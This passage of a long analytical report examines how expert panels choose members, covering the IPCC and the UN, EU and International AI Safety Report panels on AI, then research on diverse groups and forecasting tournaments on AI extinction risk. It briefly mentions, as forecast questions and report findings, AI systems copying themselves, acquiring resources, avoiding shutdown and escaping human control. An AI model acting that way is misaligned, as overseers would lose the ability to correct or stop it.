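The IPCC's defenders can point out that critics have many ways to take part. Any of the 195 member governments, including those that oppose limits on fossil fuels, can nominate a critic, and so can an observer organisation. Experts from industry may serve. The IPCC encourages unsuccessful nominees to review the drafts, and Bureaux must seek reviewers with a range of views. These arrangements make it difficult to exclude critics completely, but nominees may not be appointed, and reviewers can neither outvote the authors nor stay in the process longer than they do.

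An absence of critics from one chapter would prove little. If 3 percent of the qualified experts in a field rejected its main conclusion, a team of 12 drawn at random would include none of them about 69 percent of the time. Working Group I's 193 authors, however, would be expected to include about six, so a complete absence there would call for an explanation. A proper test of the claim would require knowing which nominees had published against the mainstream position and whether they succeeded less often than others with similar records. The published statistics cannot settle the question, but member governments could run this test because Appendix A makes the lists of nominees available to them.

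A different complaint about narrowness has better support. Standring finds little room in the IPCC for people who question which kinds of expertise it values or its practice of not recommending policies. These critics mostly accept that humans are warming the planet. In African Arguments' *We're not quite there yet* (2024), an interviewer asked the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, about possible groupthink among authors who belong to the institutions whose models they assess. Skea did not deny the overlap, and said that the time to address it was when reports were scoped and authors selected. The reports on the 2025 selection do not give the number of mitigation volume authors who work at such institutions, although the IPCC could count them as easily as it counts newcomers.

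### American nominations without the government

The United States used to start its nominations with a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and then send the IPCC a list. This process broke down in 2025. The government did not attend the February meeting where the IPCC agreed on the outlines for the Seventh Assessment Report, and Working Group III lost the American part of its support unit when the contract ended that month.

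Universities with observer status used the IPCC's other nomination route by forming the U.S. Academic Alliance for the IPCC with the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society. AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025) announced that on 20 March the alliance opened a website where American researchers could put themselves forward. The IPCC's Bureaux still made the final choice.

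By Carbon Brief's count, the number of authors at American institutions fell from 74 in the Sixth Assessment Report to 55 in the Seventh, or from about 10 to 8 percent of the total. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Despite Trump, US Scientists Continue Work on Key Global Climate Reports* gives 46 now and 210 in the fifth cycle, but those two figures may not cover the same reports and roles. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had eight authors in the Sixth Assessment Report and has one in the Seventh, who is listed as having retired in April 2025.

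The alliance, USAA-IPCC, says it formed partly to prepare for a full American withdrawal, which the government announced in January 2026. Under Appendix A, an observer organisation's right to nominate does not depend on its country's membership, so American universities can probably keep nominating people. Paying for them is harder, because the IPCC expects developed countries to cover their own authors' travel and reserves its trust fund for people from developing countries and economies in transition. The researcher Kristie Ebi said in Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC* that American authors would have to find the money themselves.

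## How international AI panels choose their members

Three international groups now assess AI or advise on it: a United Nations panel, the team that writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and a scientific panel under the European Union's AI Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, chairs the report team and sits on the EU panel. The IPCC aims to cover the range of scientific views, but the written rules of the UN and EU panels do not include this aim.

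### The UN panel's rules

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Like the IPCC, they may inform policy but not prescribe it.

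The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them. The resolution tells him to consider:

- outstanding expertise in AI and related fields;
- an interdisciplinary perspective;
- geographical and gender balance;
- candidates from countries at different levels of technological development;
- nominations from member states, which deserve "due consideration" but do not bind him.

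No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country.

The resolution's selection criteria do not include opinion on the risks of AI. The Secretary-General could have recommended 40 people who all expect a catastrophe, or 40 who all think the idea is absurd, as long as the list met the requirements on nationality, discipline and gender. A mix of disciplines may bring in a mix of opinions, but nobody is required to check whether it does.

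Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, when they are nominated and throughout their term. The resolution does not specify which interests disqualify a candidate or require anyone to publish the disclosures. The National Academies ask candidates to disclose public statements, but the resolution does not, so a candidate could reasonably leave out ten years of articles about the dangers of AI.

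In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, attributes these gaps to a political compromise. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution, and the panel has to write its own procedures. At the IPCC, member governments decide the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The AI panel's arrangement protects its experts better from governments, but it also lets the experts decide how to police their own conflicts of interest and settle their own disagreements.

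### From 2,600 applicants to 40 members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. About one applicant in 65 got a seat, a much smaller share than at the IPCC. With so many applicants, the selectors could probably have met their aims on region and gender with several quite different mixes of opinion. The UN reports that the panel has 19 women and 21 men but gives no figures on members' views.

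The Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) from the UN's regional information centre, UNRIC. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States was objecting to having a UN panel at all, so choosing different members would not have resolved its objection.

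Ukraine's representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about one member, Russia's nominee, because of his ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The representative evidently meant Andrei Neznamov, who according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The National Academies would have to ask whether the panel's work could directly affect his employer, but the UN resolution contains no such test. The Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, so Ukraine could not reject one person without withholding its support from the other 39.

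Before the panel had met, Britain's representative urged its new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed.

### What the biographies show

The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. As with the IPCC, the distribution is different when members are counted by workplace instead of nationality. At least seven members work mainly at American universities or companies, though only two of them are listed under the United States. Of the eight members from African countries, four are professors at universities in Europe or North America. The limit of two members per affiliation reduces this concentration a little. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, so neither could have supplied a third of any nationality.

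Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. The United Nations' biographies list their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. He doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence, although independence from technology companies was one of the few things governments widely agreed on. Members from the industry bring inside knowledge, but the panel's first report names Meta's Llama and Sberbank's GigaChat in its discussion of open models and does not identify who wrote which part, so readers cannot tell whether the members from Meta and Sberbank helped draft that passage.

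As with the food additive panel, the biographies are a poor guide to members' opinions.

### The chair and the advisers

The *International AI Safety Report* has a simpler structure and gives one person more authority. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for the report. The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

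More than 100 experts, led by the chair, contributed to the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members advise the chair on content and promote the findings at home. The British government's list of these advisers includes both officials and academics. Canada, for instance, nominated its Chief Science Advisor, and Brazil nominated a mathematics and computing professor from São Paulo.

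Bengio states in the *International AI Safety Report* that the advisers "provided technical feedback only". This is nearly the reverse of the IPCC's procedure, where governments have to agree on every line of a summary. An adviser who thinks the AI report exaggerates or plays down a danger can tell the chair, but the chair and the writers decide whether to change the text. This makes it hard for a government to remove a finding it dislikes, but it also makes the report depend heavily on the chair's judgement.

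Bengio's views on AI risk are well known. When the UN panel published its first report, he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026). The National Academies would consider whether a group with such a chair needed members with contrasting views. Bengio and colleagues describe the contributors as representing "diverse perspectives and disciplines", which may well be true, but this description does not show how many of them share the chair's assessment.

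The report focuses on identifying AI's risks and evaluating ways to reduce them, though it acknowledges AI's benefits. Judge Gesell's approach to Reagan's committee seems useful here. A group of risk specialists may be balanced enough to describe what could go wrong but not to decide whether the benefits are worth the risks. The number of pages on danger is therefore not a finding about how AI's dangers compare with its usefulness.

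### The EU's scientific panel

The EU panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and also helps national authorities. The Commission asked for applications in June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and named the 60 members a year later (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

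*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the European Commission chooses the members of its AI expert panel. Each EU country, as well as Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, must have between one and three members, provided that suitable people apply and the panel can still cover the necessary expertise. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers the one whose gender is underrepresented.

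The regulation gives "diverse perspectives" as a reason for admitting people from elsewhere in the world, so it treats perspective as a matter of nationality. It requires impartiality and objectivity but does not require the Commission to find people who disagree with each other about AI.

The EU's conflict-of-interest rules are much stricter than the UN's. Throughout their two-year term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The UN members from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft could therefore not serve on the EU panel. The ban does not cover work before the appointment, so an engineer could leave an AI company one month and join the panel the next. Experts must declare any interest that might compromise their impartiality or that others could reasonably think compromises it, including relevant circumstances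 of close family members. The panel's secretariat must publish these declarations with the experts' CVs.

Companies sit on a separate Advisory Forum with civil society groups and academics. The Commission has therefore kept experts and representatives separate, unlike some American agencies.

The European Commission's list of members, updated in November 2026, has 60 names. Of these, 49 are nationals of the EU, Norway or Iceland, one more than the required minimum, and they include at least one from each of the 27 EU countries. The other 11 include Bengio, a Canadian, and two Americans. The members put forward Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

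Ó hÉigeartaigh works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. According to the University of Cambridge, two other current members of the centre and two former members also joined the panel. The Commission lists the five as Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, so its limits on nationality do not account for their shared link to the centre. The UN's rule on affiliations would have excluded one of the three current members. People from one centre may disagree about AI, but they have probably read more of the same papers and talked to more of the same colleagues than five strangers would have.

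### Why votes make opinion matter more

Members of the UN and EU panels who disagree with their colleagues can argue for different wording, but EU members can also be outvoted. Under the European Commission's regulation, at least a simple majority of the EU panel's members, or 31 of 60, must support sending the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about the risks of a general-purpose model. The member in charge of a task can ask the Commission to demand information from a company if a third of the panel supports the request.

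The mix of opinion could decide what the panel does. If 35 members thought a model's behaviour alarming and 25 thought the evidence too weak, the panel could issue an alert. Eight different appointments might reverse the result. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on questions of this kind, covering incidents in which people lost control of AI models, whether models can still be monitored, and AI systems that improve themselves.

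The case for considering candidates' opinions is probably strongest for the EU panel, because a vote on an alert has to come out one way or the other, while a consensus report can explain both positions and how much support each has. But the EU panel's rules give candidates' opinions no more weight than the UN's do.

The table compares the three groups. The UN panel's entry on disagreement describes its first report. The first two rows for the *International AI Safety Report* cover its advisers, not its writers.

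| | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report* | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Experts apply; governments may nominate | Governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD | Experts apply |
| Who appoints | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The nominating bodies choose their advisers | European Commission |
| What is balanced | Expertise, region, gender, level of development | Countries among advisers; disciplines and "perspectives" among writers | Expertise, nationality, gender |
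| What the public can see | Names, short biographies, donors | Names of contributors and advisers | Names, CVs, declarations of interest |
| How disagreement is handled | A general statement of "broad consensus" | Advisers comment; the chair and writers decide | Majority votes |

### The complaint from Umeå

The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. A week later, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the report emphasises catastrophic risk and frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and covers the inequalities and scattered harms of existing systems in much less depth. In their view, this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the panel's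 most prominent members.

The five critics did not doubt those members' integrity, but they objected that the panel had not explained how it selected and ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether a topic was prominent because of its importance or because of who sat on the panel. They also thought the report understated disagreement, which the panel's mandate is to document. One of the five, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

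The first part of the complaint is only partly right. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) does state that its main topic is general-purpose systems. The first of its eight main findings is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and another is about the risk of losing control of AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. But judging by the space it gives them, the report does not neglect existing harms. Its other main findings deal with subjects such as neglected languages, the gap between rich and poor countries, disinformation and children's rights. Two of the seven chapters on particular domains are about human rights, democracy, culture and child safety. The summary's discussion of risks covers sexual abuse images, deepfakes and chatbots that harm users' mental health before it covers catastrophe.

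The launch fits the complaint better. Both quotations from the co-chairs in the United Nations' press release stress very large dangers. Bengio spoke of catastrophic harm, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, said the risks to "our species" were too high. Many people will have read the press release but not the report.

### Whose agenda?

Specialists in catastrophic risk do not appear to dominate the panel, judging by the member list. Only two of the 40 biographies, those of Qinghua Lu and Maximilian Nickel, mention AI safety or alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Bengio also works in this area, though his biography does not mention it. Most of the others work on subjects such as health, language, robotics or the design of software for human users.

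Three members can still have a lot of influence if one of them is co-chair. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* at least six times, including for one of its central ideas, the "evidence dilemma" that policymakers must either act before the evidence is in or wait until it may be too late. Readers who see the idea in both reports may think two panels reached it independently, when one took it from the other and Bengio led both.

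However, the report's contents match members' interests well beyond catastrophic risk. A box on why fluent text is easier to produce than true text comes from an article by Bernhard Schölkopf, a member. The figures on neglected languages come from a paper that another member, Anna Korhonen, co-wrote. The passages on disinformation and on children match the work of Ressa and of Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's rights. Tucker and colleagues noticed the match in the one area where they disliked the emphasis. One would expect this pattern when busy experts write a report in three months, since people draw on the work they know. It suggests that the panel's composition affects the contents throughout the report, which makes the lack of any check on opinion more important.

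### What became of the disagreements

The complaint about smoothing over disagreement is stronger. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its report as "a broad consensus" and says no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues slightly misquote this as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members objected to something. But they are right that the statement is nearly useless to a reader, because it would be true whether one member objected to a footnote or 15 rejected a main finding.

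The report records disagreement on some subjects. The economic forecasts it cites range from a productivity gain of under 1 percent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. It also cites an American study that found falling employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. On elections, it notes that experts dispute whether some cases amount to AI-enabled interference. It lists seven areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including the labour market, the environment and the use of AI by terrorists or criminals to make biological weapons.

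That list, which the panel presents as a set of examples, does not include loss of control. The panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as systems become able to act on their own, and that reliable methods of keeping control are lacking. It does not describe the position of researchers who consider the danger remote, or explain why it found them unconvincing. The panel may be right about the danger, but its report gives readers less information about how divided experts are on loss of control than on wages.

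Perhaps all 40 members agreed. Perhaps the doubters gave way, or specialists in other fields deferred to colleagues who knew more about the subject. The panel, which met once in person for three days and more than 60 times online, may also have run out of time. The published report does not show which explanation is correct, and the selection rules do not help, because they did not require anyone to find out the members' views beforehand.

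The same text does not discuss human extinction, and it covers AI-assisted pandemics only briefly and cautiously. People with the opposite worry, who think those are the most important risks, could complain that the panel gave these risks too little space. They would face the same difficulty as the Umeå researchers, because the panel has not explained how it ranked its topics.

### Independence and the proposed remedies

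The resolution gives governments no power to approve the panel's reports, and the United Nations says the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The published rules are therefore clearer than Tucker and colleagues suggest, since they also found it unclear whether governments could filter the reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. Concern about the panel's support staff is more reasonable. According to Oweke, governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several agencies. The head of that office now coordinates the secretariat, though other agencies contribute staff and the three people who help with editing answer to the panel on content.

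The UN panel has named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. It has not disclosed the amounts or any conditions. The Umeå researchers asked it to publish both, along with every member's declaration of interests, and to set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with the power to require members to step aside. The EU panel already publishes its members' declarations, which suggests that experts would also serve on the UN panel if it did the same.

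They also proposed publishing a method for reaching conclusions and defining consensus, keeping fuller records of deliberations, pooling funding, and firmly separating the panel from its secretariat. They wanted the panel to set out competing scientific positions, with the evidence for each and how strong that evidence is. All of these proposals would apply to the panel's existing 40 members. On membership, they asked only for "attention to balance in author teams" and did not say whether they meant balance of disciplines, regions, interests or opinions.

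## Whether mixing opposed experts improves a panel's judgement

The Umeå researchers wanted balanced author teams but did not explain what balance would achieve. A panel that includes opposed experts might produce more accurate estimates, give a better account of the arguments, or win more trust from readers. The first two do not always occur together, since a report can describe both sides of a dispute fairly and still greatly overestimate the risk.

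Most of the formal arguments for mixed groups are about accuracy, and the simplest of them is about averages.

### When errors cancel out

The social scientist Scott Page has popularised an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose n people estimate a number whose true value is θ. Call person i's estimate sᵢ and the average of all the estimates c. Then:

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)²

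The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates, which measures how much the estimates differ. The identity follows from writing each person's error as (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ), where sᵢ is the person's estimate, c is the group's average and θ is the true value, then squaring it and averaging over the group. The cross term disappears because differences from an average add up to zero.

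The table works this out for three groups when the true value is 10.

| Estimates | Average | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 16 | 10 | 18.67 | 18.67 | 0 |
| 9, 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9, 11, 40 | 20 | 300.67 | 200.67 | 100 |

The people who guessed 6, 8 and 16 were each wrong by at least two units, but their errors cancelled, so their average was the correct answer, 10. The pair who guessed 9 and 11 also averaged 10, until somebody joined them with an estimate of 40. The newcomer raised the variance of the guesses by about 200 but the average individual squared error by about 300, so the group's squared error rose from 0 to 100. Greater diversity reduces the group's error only when the variance rises by more than the average individual squared error does.

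The theorem guarantees that the squared error of the group's average estimate is no larger than the members' average squared error. The group's average may still be much worse than the best member's estimate. The theorem does not imply that a more diverse group is more accurate, though people sometimes read it that way. Raising the variance of the estimates would improve accuracy if the individual errors stayed the same, but a new member changes both.

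A new member whose error runs the other way can improve a panel's average estimate, even if her error is much larger. Suppose the average estimate of 12 panellists is 2 units too high. A thirteenth member improves it if her estimate is between 2 units too high and 50 units too low. But if the 12 already have the right average, any newcomer who is not exactly right makes it worse. A selector who suspects that a field leans one way therefore has a reason to appoint somebody from the other side, even somebody who is probably further from the truth, but this works only if his suspicion is correct.

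### Does diversity trump ability?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, reported that a randomly selected team solved problems better than a team of the best individual performers. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". They attributed the result to similarity among the best performers in a large pool, who therefore contribute much the same thing. In *Making the Difference*, Page applied this reasoning to companies and argued that people with diverse tools can outperform people of high ability at both prediction and problem solving.

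The team members in the 2004 experiment were algorithms, and their task was to find the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a loop. Each algorithm was a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20, which allows 6,840 possible lists. From its starting point, an algorithm checked the value that was its first number of places ahead and moved there if that value was higher. It then did the same with its second number, and so on, until none of its three jumps led to an improvement. As a team, the ten algorithms with the best individual averages did worse than ten drawn at random.

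The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem Hong and Page offered alongside the experiment is nearly empty. The theorem assumes that every algorithm sometimes fails, that all of them together always succeed, and that many copies of one algorithm do no better than a single copy. Thompson illustrates the result with a die, where each roll picks one of six algorithms. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every algorithm at least once, and a group containing all six always succeeds. If you roll 10,000 times and keep the fifty best, you will almost certainly have fifty copies of the single best algorithm, which sometimes fails. A real panel cannot consist of identical copies of one expert, so the theorem has no bearing on whom to choose.

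Thompson also repeated the simulation and got the same result. But when she assembled teams with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the experiment illustrated the benefits of randomness, not diversity, and that computer scientists have known about these benefits for decades.

Thompson is right about the theorem, but her simulation may discredit the measure of diversity more than the idea. The measure compares two lists position by position, so it treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different although both make the same jumps. In her run, three of the ten best algorithms were 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. Such a team is redundant, much as Hong and Page had suggested. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded, more moderately,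 that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

A more basic difficulty for expert panels is that panellists who disagree about whether a risk is 1 percent or 20 percent have nothing to check their suggestions against. Each algorithm, by contrast, can calculate the value of the point it has reached, which always shows whether a suggestion is an improvement. An unusual idea is much less useful to such a panel because its members can only argue about it.

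### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in three-person groups. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's preference. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

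In 2006 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Each member knew only some of the facts, and the best candidate stood out only if the members pooled what they knew. Groups that started out unanimous and wrong hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started out divided did better, even when all three members initially favored wrong candidates, and better still when one favored the right candidate. Even mistaken dissent can therefore improve a group's decision, apparently because disagreement makes people discuss the facts more thoroughly.

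Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with several versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated the group's thinking more than any of the role-players. If the same is true of scientists, a panel cannot replace a real sceptic by asking a member who disagrees with the sceptics to argue their case.

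These small groups resemble a scientific panel only loosely. They had a short, self-contained task, whereas panellists may work together for a year or more and often know each other's published positions before they meet. The 2006 task also had a best answer, which the researchers hid by giving different facts to different people. This is fairly close to an AI panel that includes former company engineers, who know things the professors do not, but much less like a panel whose members have all read the same papers and draw different conclusions.

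A study of Wikipedia comes closer to a panel's work in one respect, because its subjects wrote texts together. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues analysed millions of edits to articles about politics, social issues and science. They inferred editors' politics from how much each person contributed to conservative and liberal articles. Politically mixed teams produced better articles than teams of like-minded editors, most clearly on political subjects but also on science. The mixed teams also had longer and more substantive debates on the articles' discussion pages, and referred to Wikipedia's editing policies more often.

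Nobody assigned those editors to teams, so the difference may arise partly because important articles attract both good editors and a politically varied group of them. A well-made article can also give the wrong impression of a risk. A conservative and a liberal editor may agree completely about the chemistry they are describing, whereas opposed panellists disagree about the question itself. Encouragingly, the result still suggests that opponents can write together if they accept common rules about evidence, which brief laboratory experiments could not have shown.

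### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The closest test on AI is a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held for domain experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The participants discussed the threats for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

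Some readers thought the two sides had not engaged enough, or that the experts did not know the best arguments for worrying about AI. The institute therefore organised a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this study, which was an adversarial collaboration, a procedure in which opponents have to represent each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds.

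The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had forecast in the tournament that the chance of extinction from AI was under 1 percent. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organisers expected them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

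Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued in an online forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with a member of the other group, in which they summarised each other's views. Moderators attended about 35 of these calls. The table gives the participants' estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

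| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this slight convergence had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one of the six mentioned learning something about extinction itself, namely how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error. The study had no comparison group of people who made the same forecasts without talking to opponents, so nobody can tell how much of the movement would have happened anyway.

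The lack of convergence is harder to explain away, because the organisers gave the sceptics many chances to change their minds. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended background reading for the sceptics and helped choose the concerned participants. The sceptics' median still rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

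If a panel had to publish one number from these two groups, the result would depend heavily on how it combined their estimates. The midpoint of the final medians is about 10 percent, which is half the concerned group's estimate and more than 80 times the sceptics'. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, as forecasters also do, gives about 1.7 percent. Both methods give the groups equal weight, yet the answers differ by a factor of about six. The diversity prediction theorem guarantees that the midpoint will do no worse than the two groups do on average, but that offers very little reassurance when one of them may be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

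The organisers also chose participants from the two ends of the range, which was sensible in a study of why people disagree. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament, whose estimate was 3 percent, would probably have been too worried for the sceptical group and not worried enough for the concerned one. A panel chosen this way would exclude people with intermediate views, who might be best placed to judge between the two ends.

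### What the two sides disagreed about

The two groups seemed to understand each other. Afterwards, each gave the other side's best arguments in nearly the same terms that side used. The sceptics' main arguments were that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments need support from real examples. The concerned group stressed the speed of progress, the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals, and the commercial pressure to be careless. Some people on both sides still complained that the other side misunderstood them.

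Rosenberg and colleagues looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates most. The groups and the organisers thought of about 250 and made forecasts on 33. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find systems that can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In expectation, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

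Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.1 percent therefore cannot consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that her estimate will be 1 percent or higher by 2030, though a shocking event could still move it a long way.

The groups disagreed much less on some long-term questions than on others. The table gives the median answers.

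| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows by over 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
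| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Most sceptics expected powerful AI this century and thought it might well do terrible harm eventually, so their answers rule out the explanation that they think it will never arrive. They doubted that it would happen so soon, partly because they expected delays in robotics and in putting new systems to use, and they doubted that AI would kill literally everyone. The camps also had no uniform theory of what the danger would look like. Ten of the 22 participants thought very fast economic growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four saw no difference.

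Rosenberg and colleagues think the remaining disagreement stems from assumptions more basic than views about AI. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans. The sceptics also thought a lot would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group thought a lot would have to go right for it to survive.

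The more precise findings deserve some caution, because people's statements about what would change their minds are evidently not very stable. One question asked participants what they would believe if AI systems had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, this was one of the most alarming possibilities on the list. After about an hour's work, their median estimate of existential catastrophe in that case was 17 percent, below where it had started, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. The broad description of the disagreement is therefore more trustworthy than the ranking of cruxes.

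### How the forecasts have scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Domain experts had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

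On these four benchmarks, a group split equally between experts and superforecasters would have done worse than the experts alone, because its average probability would have been about 17 percent. The superforecasters did better on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50, so adding superforecasters to a group of experts would have brought the average closer to the truth. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, so someone choosing a panel in 2022 would have had no good reason to prefer either group on its general record.

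The hydrogen forecasts also show the limits of mixing. The midpoint of the two medians was $4.00, which had a squared error of 12.25, compared with an average of 12.5 for the two medians taken separately. Combining them therefore reduced the squared error by only 2 percent, because both groups had erred in the same direction. Members of panels on a new technology may often disagree loudly but share an assumption that turns out to be wrong.

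In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than participants' individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, a large improvement, though it did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. This supports combining forecasts from many people, but it is not evidence for choosing them from opposed camps, because the Institute did not compare mixed groups with uniform ones.

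The scores also don't show who is right about catastrophe. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk. Someone who is right about a mathematics contest can still be wrong about extinction. So although the concerned side can point out that superforecasters, who worry less about AI, were more surprised by its progress, a selector should not use short-term scores to decide which camp deserves a place on a panel.

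### What opposed members can add

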